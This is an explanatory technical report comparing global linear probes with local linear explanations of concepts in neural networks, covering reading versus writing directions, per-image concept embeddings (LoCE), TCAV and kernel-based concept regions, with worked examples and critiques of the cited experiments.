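# Local linear explanations of neural network concepts compared with global probes

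## Global linear probes and three kinds of local linear explanation

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes a new vector on. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. At each layer, an image network computes a separate activation for each patch of the image, and a language model computes one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model from 2023, each activation has 4,096 entries, and a person cannot tell what an entry stands for by looking at it.

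Interpretability researchers look for human concepts in these vectors, such as "striped", "car" or "plays the trumpet". They usually use a linear model, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the products. A *global linear probe* uses one set of weights for every input. A *local linear explanation* uses weights specific to one input or one small region of activation space (the space in which every activation is a point). The two can give different results for the same concept in the same network, and a two-dimensional example shows why.

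### The linear probe and the concept vector

The standard recipe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Freeze a trained network, run many labelled inputs through it, and record the activation h_k at layer k for each one. Then train a separate classifier on the recordings:

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

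For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, a linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 69% after the ninth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last, falling at almost every step. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but later layers rearrange the information so that a flat boundary can separate the categories. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed next to a hexadecimal dump of its file. The dump contains all the information in the photograph, but a person couldn't use it to recognize the lion.

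For a single yes-or-no concept such as "striped", W has only one row, w, and the probe's score is w·h + b. The activations with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and w points at right angles to it, toward the striped side. The vector w is the *concept vector*, which much of the literature calls a concept activation vector (CAV). Researchers often scale it to length one because only its direction matters for most purposes.

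A perfect training score can be weak evidence that a probe has learned a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted logistic regression to 148 concepts and separated every one without a training error, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were example images. Under those conditions, a linear boundary exists for almost any labelling, including a random one. Testing on held-out examples is the minimum safeguard. Control tasks, which train a probe on arbitrary labels, provide another check.

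One reason to use linear probes is practical. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so a poor score can't be the result of an unlucky optimisation run. A better reason is that the network's last layer is itself a linear classifier, and each earlier layer feeds into one that begins with weighted sums. The next layer could therefore extract in one step whatever a linear probe can, though it may not do so. A linear probe's limited power also makes its success more informative. A powerful nonlinear classifier might learn to parse sentences on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the underlying language model.

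Researchers can also add a direction to an activation. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) recounts that researchers have used probe directions both to measure models and to change what they do. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into many rarely active directions, have not consistently beaten plain linear baselines on probing tasks.

### The linear representation hypothesis

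These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods and do not test it.

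The survey distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks represent *all* the features they use as directions, from a weak version, on which they represent *some* that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version can't be refuted, because any feature that isn't represented as a direction can be treated as one the hypothesis doesn't cover.

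So Lee and Canby's group argue that the hypothesis is well defined only relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature, and a dataset. Fix all of these, and the claim becomes that some W and b exist for which

average over x in the dataset of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation at the chosen location, y(x) is the true value of the feature for input x, and ε is an error tolerance that one sets in advance. That is a statement which can turn out false.

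A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. The survey gives the example of a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones in its hidden states were only 62–75% accurate. Probes that distinguished the stones of the player to move from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. The first result alone would have suggested that the model stores the board nonlinearly. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the model doesn't encode a feature at all. The survey cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

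Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that papers tend to conflate. The first, about formation, is that the activation contains the feature in linearly decodable form. The second, about use, is that the rest of the network relies on the feature to compute the output. A probe can support the first claim, but testing the second requires intervening on the activation and observing the output.

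### Reading a concept and writing it

Even for a concept that a network represents perfectly linearly, "the direction of the concept" is ambiguous. Suppose that an activation has two entries, that the concept is present with strength α, and that some unrelated property is present with strength β. Let the network combine them like this:

h = α·(1, 0) + β·(1, 1) = (α + β, β)

One more unit of the concept moves the activation one step along (1, 0), the direction in which the network *writes* the concept. A probe that uses only h₁ gets α + β, which includes the unrelated property. To recover α, it has to compute h₁ − h₂, so its weight vector is (1, −1). This is the direction that *reads* the concept, and it lies at 45° to the writing direction. Although h₂ contains no information about the concept, it gets a weight of the same size as h₁ because it lets the probe cancel the unrelated property.

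If someone mistakes the probe's weights for the concept's direction and pushes an activation along (1, −1), the change equals 2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1). This raises the concept by two units and lowers the unrelated property by one, so if the output then shifts, they can't tell which of the two caused it.

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), dealt with analysts' habit of reading the weights of a decoder as a map of brain activity. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, carry it over to vision networks. In their account the reading direction shows *where* in an image a concept is present, and the writing direction is the one to perturb when one wants to know how a prediction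 depends on the concept. The reading vector must be perpendicular to the distractor, as (1, −1) is to (1, 1). The writing direction follows from a covariance:

s = cov(h, α) / var(α)

In the example, with α and β independent, this gives (1, 0), as it should.

For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to the mean activation of examples with the concept minus the mean of those without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this difference of means on concepts they had planted themselves, so they knew the true direction: timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and defining body parts in synthetic pictures of birds. At all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, but the classifier weights were better at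 telling the examples apart.

The directions that write and read a feature can be very far apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write a_j for the vector that writes feature j and b_i for the vector that reads feature i. If z_j is the strength of feature j, the reading of feature i is the sum over all j of z_j (b_i·a_j). For this sum to be close to z_i, b_i·a_i has to be close to 1, and b_i has to be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the other features. These conditions don't require b_i to point the same way as a_i, and Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the two are almost perpendicular for every feature while all the readings stay accurate. The two vectors must line up only if their lengths are also held near 1. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks come near the extreme case.

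In one such experiment, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026, *Pretty Linear Liars*) looked for the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and took its probabilities for the next digit as a prediction of the decade. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the other person's. An ordinary least-squares probe, the simplest kind, fitted the birth years best, but the mean squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty on large weights, reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the outcomes of the swaps reduced it to 6.4. The least-squares direction was 85° from this trained direction, and the ridge direction was 26° from it.

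The algebra explains a good part of this. Along each principal component of the activations (the perpendicular axes along which the data vary independently), the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of that component with the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. With λ = 0, a component that hardly varies gets an enormous weight as soon as it has even a small accidental covariance with the birth year. As λ grows very large, w becomes proportional to the covariance alone, and that is the writing direction of Haufe's formula. Emneby and colleagues found the best penalty in between. They had to choose it by the result of the swaps, so the probe had some help, though each candidate direction was fitted to the birth years only.

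Testing on held-out data would have exposed the bad probe in Llama, but it did not do so in a second test, on a small transformer that tracks a three-state random process. There the least-squares probe decoded unseen sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering along the least-squares probe's directions had virtually no effect.

A concept that a probe can read can also be separate from the computation that drives the model's behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of two small language models feed a probe for toxicity or truthfulness and which feed the output. Removing the components that fed only the probe made its score collapse, but no outputs flipped in three of the four combinations of model and concept, and a quarter flipped in the fourth. Removing the components that fed only the output flipped it every time and barely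 affected the probe.

### Three meanings of "local"

So far, this report has discussed using one direction for all inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines the local alternative. A global explanation is a simple model that approximates the network well over the whole range of inputs the network is for. A local explanation at an input x* only has to approximate the network well for inputs within some distance r of x*. In work on concepts, however, "local" refers to three procedures that can produce different vectors.

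A local linear explanation can be **fitted on data from one input**. For example, a layer may represent a photograph as a 14 × 14 grid of activations. If a person has outlined the car in the photograph, each of the 196 grid positions can be labelled as inside or outside the outline, which gives a small training set. A linear classifier fitted to this set finds a direction that separates the car from everything else in that photograph. Net2Vec instead fits one such set of weights to a whole collection of images. The result of the single-image fit is a reading direction and has the same limits as any other. It comes from correlations among neighbouring patches of one picture and doesn't show how the network later uses them.

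A local linear explanation can be **derived as a gradient at one input**, which requires no fitting or training set. The network, or a classifier on top of it, computes a score g from an activation h, and we differentiate g at that activation. The gradient ∇g(h) measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each entry of h. Some methods combine this local gradient with a global vector. For example, TCAV, a widely used test of concept sensitivity, takes the dot product of the gradient at one input and a concept vector fitted across many inputs.

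A local linear explanation can be **fitted to a region of activation space**, using only activations that lie near each other, whichever inputs produced them. The fitted model shows which linear rule holds on average across that region. The result depends on where the researcher sets the region's boundary, and if the region includes all activations, the result is the global probe.

In the terms of the survey's definition, fitting to one input or to one region means choosing a narrower dataset. The gradient dispenses with the dataset and depends on the function alone. What it offers is the *first-order Taylor approximation*, which treats a curved function as flat around one point:

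g(h + δ) ≈ g(h) + ∇g(h)·δ

where δ is the step away from h. For a smooth function the error shrinks roughly with the square of the step, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. The formula promises nothing about large steps. If g is a linear probe to begin with, its gradient is w at every point, and local and global agree everywhere. They part company only where the score curves.

### A score that multiplies two coordinates

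The simplest curved score that makes trouble is a product. Let the activation have two entries, h₁ and h₂, independent of each other and each symmetric about zero, and let the concept score be

g(h) = h₁·h₂

The score is high when the entries have the same sign and low when the signs differ. The two entries determine it completely.

A global linear model fitted by least squares gives h₁ a weight equal to the covariance of g with h₁ divided by the variance of h₁. That covariance is the mean of h₁²·h₂. Because h₁ and h₂ are independent, this equals the mean of h₁² times the mean of h₂, and the mean of h₂ is zero. The weight on h₂ is zero for the same reason, so the best linear fit explains none of the variance in g. A researcher using only this probe would report that the layer contains no information about the concept.

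A linear explanation works better near any single point. The gradient of h₁·h₂ is (h₂, h₁), so at the point (2, 1), where the score is 2, it is (1, 2). For the small step (−0.1, +0.1), the gradient predicts a change of 1·(−0.1) + 2·(0.1) = +0.10. The true new score is 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09, a change of +0.09. The prediction is very close, even though the gradient was derived without data. The gradient also shows that increasing h₂ raises the score twice as fast as increasing h₁ at this point, which the global fit missed entirely.

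The same gradient gives a poor estimate of the score at (−1, −1). The step is (−3, −2), so the prediction is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5, but the true score is 1, so even the sign is wrong. For this function, the approximation error is exactly the product of the two steps, −0.01 in the first case and 6 in the second, so it grows quickly as both steps get larger. We have no such formula for a real network, so we have to measure the range over which a gradient is accurate.

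A regional fit can explain most of the variance in the score and still be wrong about which way the score moves at a particular point. Suppose that each entry is spread evenly between −3 and 3, and that the plane is split into one half where h₂ is positive and another where it is negative. The best linear fit is 1.5·h₁ in the upper half and −1.5·h₁ in the lower half. Together, these two fits explain 75% of the variance, none of which the global fit explained. But at (2, 1), which lies in the upper half, the regional fit predicts that the small step above will change the score by −0.15, when the actual change is +0.09. Fitting a smaller region corrects the direction. In the square that extends one unit in each direction from (2, 1), the linear fit has weights (1, 2), the same as the gradient, and explains 94% of the variance.

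Local linear explanations don't help at every point. At (0, 0), the gradient is (0, 0), and a linear fit over a square centred there has zero weights however small the square is. So a zero gradient at one point is poor evidence that the entries don't matter.

The colours of the Othello stones have the same structure. Whether a stone is black depends on whether it is "mine" and whether "I" am playing black. If each is coded as +1 or −1, colour is the product of the two. Within any single position, the player to move is fixed, so colour is a linear function of mine-or-yours, with a plus sign on black's moves and a minus sign on white's. When all the positions are pooled, these opposite relationships offset each other, which would account for much of the gap between the two kinds of probe.

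Averaging local explanations to get a global one can cause the same cancellation. The gradient of the product is (h₂, h₁), and its average over all inputs is the pair of means, (0, 0), even though every individual gradient except the one at the origin is nonzero. If h₁ and h₂ were always positive, the average gradient would be positive in both entries and would describe the score tolerably well. Averaging keeps the part of a local explanation that stays the same from input to input, and the size of that part depends on the network, the concept and the inputs included in the average.

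## Concept vectors fitted to one image at a time

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fit a separate concept vector to each outlined photograph, as in the car example of the previous section. They call each vector a local concept embedding (LoCE). A thousand photographs of cars give a thousand car vectors, which researchers can cluster, average or search for outliers.

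Mikriukov and colleagues mainly compare their method with Net2Vec (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which trains a single car vector on all the photographs together. They kept the rest of the method as similar as they could, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of fitting a vector to one photograph at a time.

### One mask predictor, two training sets

Both methods try to redraw the human outline from the network's activations. An activation has C entries, and tracing one entry across the whole grid gives a coarse grey picture called a channel. The concept vector v holds one weight per channel. Adding up the weighted channels and enlarging the result gives a map of scores:

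P(v; x) = p(v₁·f₁(x) + v₂·f₂(x) + … + v_C·f_C(x))

Here f_k(x) is channel k for image x, and p is the rescaling. A sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as "car" if that value exceeds 0.5. The predictor has no offset, so this happens exactly when the score is above zero.

Net2Vec picks the vector with the smallest total loss over the whole set X of training images:

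v = argmin over v of Σ_{x in X} L(P(v; x), c_x)

where c_x is the human mask for image x and L measures how badly the two masks disagree. LoCE solves the same problem with a single image in the set:

v_x = argmin over v of L(P(v; x), c_x)

Vision transformers process an image as a list of patches. For these networks, Mikriukov's group arranges the patches back into their grid and drops any token that doesn't belong to a patch.

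The loss has to deal with the fact that most pixels in most photographs are background. Let m be the share of pixels inside the human mask, and let α = 1 − m. The paper gives the loss as an average over all N pixels:

L = (1/N) Σ [α·σ(P)·c + (1 − α)·(1 − σ(P))·(1 − c)]

where c is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Suppose that a car covers a tenth of a 100 × 100 image. Its 1,000 pixels get a weight of 0.9 each and the 9,000 background pixels get 0.1 each, so both groups count for 900 in total. A vector can't do well by declaring the whole picture background.

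This formula has the wrong sign. Inside the mask the second term is zero, and the first grows as σ(P) approaches 1, the correct value. Outside the mask the first term is zero, and the second grows as σ(P) approaches 0, also the correct value. A perfect predicted mask therefore gives 2m(1 − m), or 0.18 for this car, while a mask of everything except the car gives 0. Anyone who implements the method by minimising the loss as printed will get inverted masks. The masks in the paper do match the objects, so the software presumably maximises the expression or minimises its negative, and the error shouldn't affect the results.

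The formula also lacks the logarithms of ordinary cross-entropy. Without them the problem is no longer convex, so a fit can fail because of where the optimiser starts. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore counted how often a fit failed completely, with no overlap between the predicted and human masks, on 950 images. Starting with every weight at one worked very badly at some layers, including one in the object detector DETR where 96.6% of the fits failed. Starting from zero cut that failure rate to 1.2%. Zero was the best starting point overall, but 96.7% of the fits still failed at the earliest tested layer of the transformer SWIN.

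A start from zero has a neat consequence. Every pixel begins with σ = 0.5, and the gradient of the agreement with respect to v works out as

m(1 − m)/4 · (mean activation inside the mask − mean activation outside it)

The first gradient therefore lies along the difference of means, which Pahde and colleagues found to be closer to a concept's true direction than a classifier's weights are. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight up or down by the learning rate, 0.1. Later steps turn the vector toward the direction that best separates the two groups of pixels. The fit stops after 50 passes over the training set, which means 50 steps for a single image.

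Before computing the loss, the method rescales both the activations and the human mask to 100 × 100. At 50 × 50, some small objects lose every pixel of their mask, leaving nothing to fit. In DETR's first tested layer, the failure rate was 8.4% at 50 × 50 and 0.9% at 100 × 100. Rescaling to 200 × 200 removed the remaining failures in that layer but took four times the computation.

### This cat against this sofa

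A LoCE only has to separate the cats in one picture from the rest of that picture, whereas a Net2Vec vector has to separate any cat from any background. The LoCE therefore depends heavily on what else is in the picture. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the LoCE for a cat on a sofa as roughly "fluffy minus sofa" and the one for a cat beside a dog as roughly "fluffy minus dog".

A concept vector fitted to one image can fail on another. Suppose activations have three entries, for fur, upholstery and snout, and that a cat gives (1, 0, 0), a sofa (0, 1, 0) and a dog (1, 0, 1). In a photograph of a cat and a sofa, the vector (1, −1, 0) separates the two, scoring the cat at 1 and the sofa at −1. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, however, the same vector also scores the dog at 1, so the dog counts as a cat. Fitting to this second photograph might instead give (1, 0, −2), which scores the cat at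 1 and the dog at −1.

Training on both photographs at once could find (1, −1, −2), which handles all three. Averaging the two local vectors instead gives (1, −0.5, −1), and the dog now scores 0, on the boundary. Each local vector has a weight that is zero in the other, so averaging halves it.

A LoCE is a reading direction in the sense of the previous section, and many of its weights may be there to cancel the surroundings. That makes a LoCE fitted to one image of a cat a poor general cat detector. Mikriukov and colleagues don't expect a single LoCE to work on other images, but they find the context useful for image search. The nearest neighbours of the vector for a cat next to a monitor were mostly cats near monitors or laptops. A query with people playing baseball also returned images of people skiing, with no stadium present, so the vectors seem to have grouped sports more broadly than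 a person would.

### Near cars, distant cars and outliers

Collecting many vectors helps because a concept may occupy several separate places in activation space, and a global vector averages over them. Global vectors could instead be trained on small random subsets, but a subset is very unlikely to isolate a rare kind of car. If 10 of 100 car images show distant cars, the chance that a random draw of 10 contains all the distant ones is about 6 in 100 trillion, and the chance that it contains at least seven is below one in a million. Subsets of one image avoid this problem unless the image contains both near and distant cars.

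To find the groups, Mikriukov's team cluster the LoCEs of a concept from the bottom up, at each step merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. Cutting the resulting tree at some height leaves a handful of clusters. The mean of the vectors in each cluster becomes a new concept vector, which can predict masks for other images just as a Net2Vec vector can.

For cars, the averaged vectors from the two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, picked out near, mid-distance and distant cars, while those from the four image classifiers picked out only the near and mid-distance ones. A plausible suggested explanation is that the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, whose pictures mostly show one large object, and that their deep layers have coarse grids on which a distant car hardly registers. Vectors for people formed small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and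 surfing.

The researchers chose the height of the cut by hand, so the number of sub-concepts is partly their decision. The clusters do show that different weights separate near and distant cars from their surroundings, but they don't show whether the network uses the distinction between near and distant cars in its later computation.

Outliers are the LoCEs with the largest total Euclidean distance to all the other LoCEs of the same concept. Inspecting their images turned up a capybara whose human-drawn mask was an unfilled outline, a "person" with only a hand in the photograph, and cats sharing a sofa with dogs. The first is a labelling error that someone can fix, and finding such errors may be the most immediately practical use of the method.

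A weakness of this distance is that it depends on a vector's length. Tripling a LoCE moves it far from its neighbours but leaves its thresholded mask unchanged, because no score changes sign. Some outliers could therefore be vectors of unusual length that point in an ordinary direction. Mikriukov and colleagues leave open whether the outliers come from images on which the network makes mistakes.

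### How well the masks match

The main experiment used six networks: the convolutional classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, the transformer classifiers ViT and SWIN, and the two detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues took 2,382 images from the validation set of MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with object outlines. From these they used 3,212 segmentations of 19 concepts (people, vehicles and animals). They also added 165 photographs of capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training.

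They scored masks by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two masks divided by their combined area. Besides Net2Vec, they used two sparser baselines. Net2Vec-16 keeps only 16 nonzero weights, and NetDissect (Bau et al., 2017) represents a concept by a single channel. The table gives the mean IoU on the MS COCO concepts at the second of the three depths they compared, because they report all six networks at that depth but not at the first.

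| Network | LoCE, own image | Best-matching cluster average | Average of all LoCEs | Net2Vec | Net2Vec-16 | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ViT | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
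| SWIN | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The first column isn't comparable with the others. Each LoCE is fitted to one image and its mask, then scored on that same mask, so these are training scores. The other five columns use vectors that have to serve many images, but the paper states no held-out split for them either. The cluster averages have an extra advantage because each image gets the best-matching of several vectors. The wording suggests that the human mask determines the best match, in which case the choice couldn't be made for an unlabelled photograph. NetDissect is at a disadvantage because the comparison applies the same cut-off, a score of zero, to every method, although NetDissect was designed to use its own threshold.

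With those reservations, the cluster averages beat Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 layers in the full comparison, which is decent evidence that a few vectors describe a concept better than one. The average of all LoCEs did worse than Net2Vec in all 17 layers, often by a wide margin, as expected from the cat and dog arithmetic.

The advantage of the single-image fits shrinks with depth. In ViT's last tested layer, LoCE and Net2Vec tie at 0.52, and in EfficientNet's, LoCE scores 0.54 and Net2Vec 0.53. For animals in that EfficientNet layer, Net2Vec is ahead, 0.64 to 0.58. LoCE can fit any vector to each image, including Net2Vec's, so the best local vector can never have a lower IoU than the global one on the same image. The local optimisation must therefore have missed the best vector for some images, because of the non-convex loss, the limit of 50 steps, or the mismatch between the loss and IoU.

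The capybaras make the training scores even harder to interpret. At an intermediate layer in DETR's convolutional part, the mean IoU of LoCEs was 0.91 for capybaras and 0.75 for the MS COCO concepts, which DETR had learned to detect. The capybara scores were probably higher because most of the photographs are simple close-ups. But a LoCE can score highly on the image it was fitted to even if the network hasn't learned the concept, because features that distinguish brown fur from grass are enough.

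### More weights than positions

For some of the layers that Mikriukov and colleagues tested, a linear model can overfit the few activations of one image. This follows from algebra and contradicts their claim that a linear model is too simple to do so.

ViT-B/16, the ViT version tested, divides a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 positions. The activation at each position has 768 entries, so a fit to one image has 768 weights and only 196 labels.

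Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix H with 196 rows and 768 columns, and let t be any list of 196 target scores. If the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, then H·Hᵀ has an inverse and

v = Hᵀ(H·Hᵀ)⁻¹t

gives H·v = t exactly. Set t to +10 inside a mask and −10 outside it, and the linear model reproduces that mask on the grid, whichever mask it is. It could be a cat, a checkerboard or the result of 196 coin tosses. There are about 10⁵⁹ possible masks on this grid, and a suitable v exists for every one of them.

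Rescaling to 100 × 100 produces 10,000 pixels, but interpolation makes each new activation a weighted sum of the original 196, so the data still have at most 196 independent directions.

In some layers, the linear model is too small to fit an arbitrary mask. For an image of the same size, EfficientNet's earliest tested layer has 80 channels and 196 positions, but its last tested layer has 320 channels and 49 positions. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) defends the approach by counting typically at most 500 weights and at least 256 positions per image, and concludes that there are at least five examples per weight. That ratio is correct for ten pooled images, as in Net2Vec, but a single image gives only about half an example per weight. The paper also describes the "local overfitting" of LoCEs, which it treats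 as useful because it preserves the variety among images.

The algebra shows that a vector exists for any mask, but the fitting procedure may not find it. Neighbouring patches have similar activations, so separating them arbitrarily may take enormous weights, which 50 steps of about 0.1 can't reach. Some fits scored below Net2Vec on their own images, which suggests that this happens. ViT's mean IoUs of 0.52 to 0.66 may be further evidence, but a 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to trace a fine outline, so even a perfect fit at all 196 positions would score below 1.

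Clustering is better evidence that the vectors contain more than chance details of one image. LoCEs from different photographs of cats often lie near each other, which would be unlikely if each were an arbitrary solution to an underdetermined problem. However, the share of nearest neighbours with the same concept varies widely between networks and layers. *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) also reports concept clusters in networks pretrained on street scenes without labels. The clusters were most distinct in a network that had learned to remove noise from images.

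Vectors fitted to photographs of cats on sofas might cluster even with random masks, because the photographs have similar activations. Plain gradient descent from zero can only build v from the activations of the image it is fitting. AdamW's rescaling loosens that constraint, but every step still depends on those activations. Repeating the whole procedure with wrong masks, as in the control tasks mentioned earlier, would show how much of the clustering remains. Mikriukov's ablations vary the starting values, the resolution and the image noise, but always keep the true mask. A second useful baseline would search for similar images using their activations directly, without fitting vectors. If that search did as well, the fitting would be adding little.

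The noise experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers added noise to 950 images, refitted the vectors with the original masks, and correlated the new weights with the old. With Gaussian noise at 1% of the maximum pixel value, the mean correlation was between 0.79 and 1.00, depending on the network and layer. At 10%, it was between 0.47 and 0.85. When 1% of the pixels were turned black or white, it was between 0.40 and 0.82, and below 0.6 in 7 of 17 layers. The paper's description of the vectors as consistently robust is therefore too strong. ViT was the most stable network in nearly every condition, even though it is one of the networks where a vector exists for any mask. A small change to the image changes the activations only slightly, so refitting a meaningless mask could also give a stable vector.

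### Changing the background

Schwalbe and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to test a single LoCE on new images, the usual test for overfitting, because it was not trained to generalise, but they do test averages. They fitted vectors for 50 concepts from ImageNetS50, a subset of ImageNet, and 20 from PASCAL VOC, both collections of photographs with outlined objects, and tested on separate images. In the late layers of seven networks, the average of all LoCEs reached a mean IoU of 0.48, compared with 0.45 for Net2Vec. In the early layers, the scores were 0.27 and 0.23.

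This reverses the earlier ranking, in which the overall average always performed worse than Net2Vec. The later study replaced the original loss with weighted cross-entropy, which is more stable. That may explain the reversal, but the images and training schedules also changed. Whatever the cause, the averages couldn't segment new photographs if the individual vectors were pure noise, so the vectors must share a component that remains after averaging. It is unknown how much of any single LoCE consists of that component.

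Schwalbe's group mainly wanted to know how much of a concept vector reflects the background. They cut objects out of their photographs, pasted them onto scenes of ten kinds, and compared the IoU on each kind with the IoU on arbitrary pasted scenes. Engine rooms were the hardest background for most concepts. For boats, Net2Vec's IoU was 37.9% lower in engine rooms and 21.1% higher on open land.

The paper emphasizes animals on roads, where a hidden weakness could be dangerous, but the effects it reports for them are small. On road scenes, Net2Vec lost 2.2% for African elephants and 0.9% for red foxes, and gained 0.7% for wild boars. The large losses on roads were for other things, such as boats (10.9%) and street signs (9.7%). The general finding that backgrounds matter is much better supported than the example of animals on roads.

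Keeping an object's original background helped the averaged LoCEs more than Net2Vec for 16 of the 20 PASCAL VOC concepts. Net2Vec segmented sheep 17.5% better in their original photographs than on arbitrary scenes, while the averaged LoCEs segmented them 38.6% better. For cats, the gains were 10.6% and 31.5%. Each LoCE is fitted to separate a concept from the background of a single image, and the average apparently retains some information about those backgrounds. Pasting objects onto new scenes can leave visible edges, and an indoor scene may contain an unlabelled chair when the concept is "chair", but these problems affect both methods.

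Training on randomised backgrounds made both kinds of vector less dependent on the background. They did better on pasted scenes, with little or no loss on the original photographs, and one new background per object was enough. When the researchers refitted a LoCE to the same object on a different kind of background, its direction changed a good deal, and much more than that of the corresponding Net2Vec vector. Averaging removed most of that difference.

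## Linear approximations of a concept classifier around one input

Even if a vector separates a cat from a sofa in one photograph, the network's output may not depend on the cat. Derivatives can show whether it does, at least for small changes. The best-known method that uses them is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### A local sensitivity along a global direction

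TCAV starts with the weight vector v of an ordinary global probe, for example one for "striped". For a new photograph with activation h, the sensitivity of the "zebra" score f to stripes is

S(h) = ∇f(h)·v / ‖v‖

The sensitivity S is a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score in 90% of zebra photographs. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a barely positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

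Because v is the same for every photograph, S varies only if the layers above the chosen one are nonlinear. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's entries, so at that layer S is the same for every input and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) therefore left that layer out of one TCAV comparison in *Concept Gradient*.

*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) presents global-to-local concept attribution, which also combines a global vector with a local quantity, but uses relevance instead of a gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Motzkus and colleagues interrupt the process at one layer, keep only the part of the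 relevance that lies along the concept vector, and propagate that part to the pixels. The resulting heat map shows where the concept contributed to a particular detection.

Motzkus and colleagues applied this to two object detectors. For some detected people, the heat maps for "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign" concentrated on those objects, which suggests that the detector partly relies on what is near a person. They also ranked photographs by the share of relevance along the "wheel" vector. Photographs with similar shares tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. They therefore think a global vector may capture only certain views of a wheel rather than the whole concept.

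### Concepts as regions

One way to let the direction vary is to replace the linear classifier with a curved one. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can separate its classes linearly without separating concepts that way. Suppose that a layer puts tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one of these animals from the other three, but no straight line has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. ("Striped" is here the sign of h₁·h₂, the product from the opening section.)

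Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that examples with the concept lie in different clusters from examples without it. They measure closeness with a kernel, a function κ(h, h′) that is large when two activations are near each other. With N positive examples p and N negative examples q, the concept density is

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, p) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, q)

It is positive where positive examples predominate. A support vector classifier trained with the same kind of kernel decides whether an activation lies in the concept's region, and it needs only some of the examples at test time.

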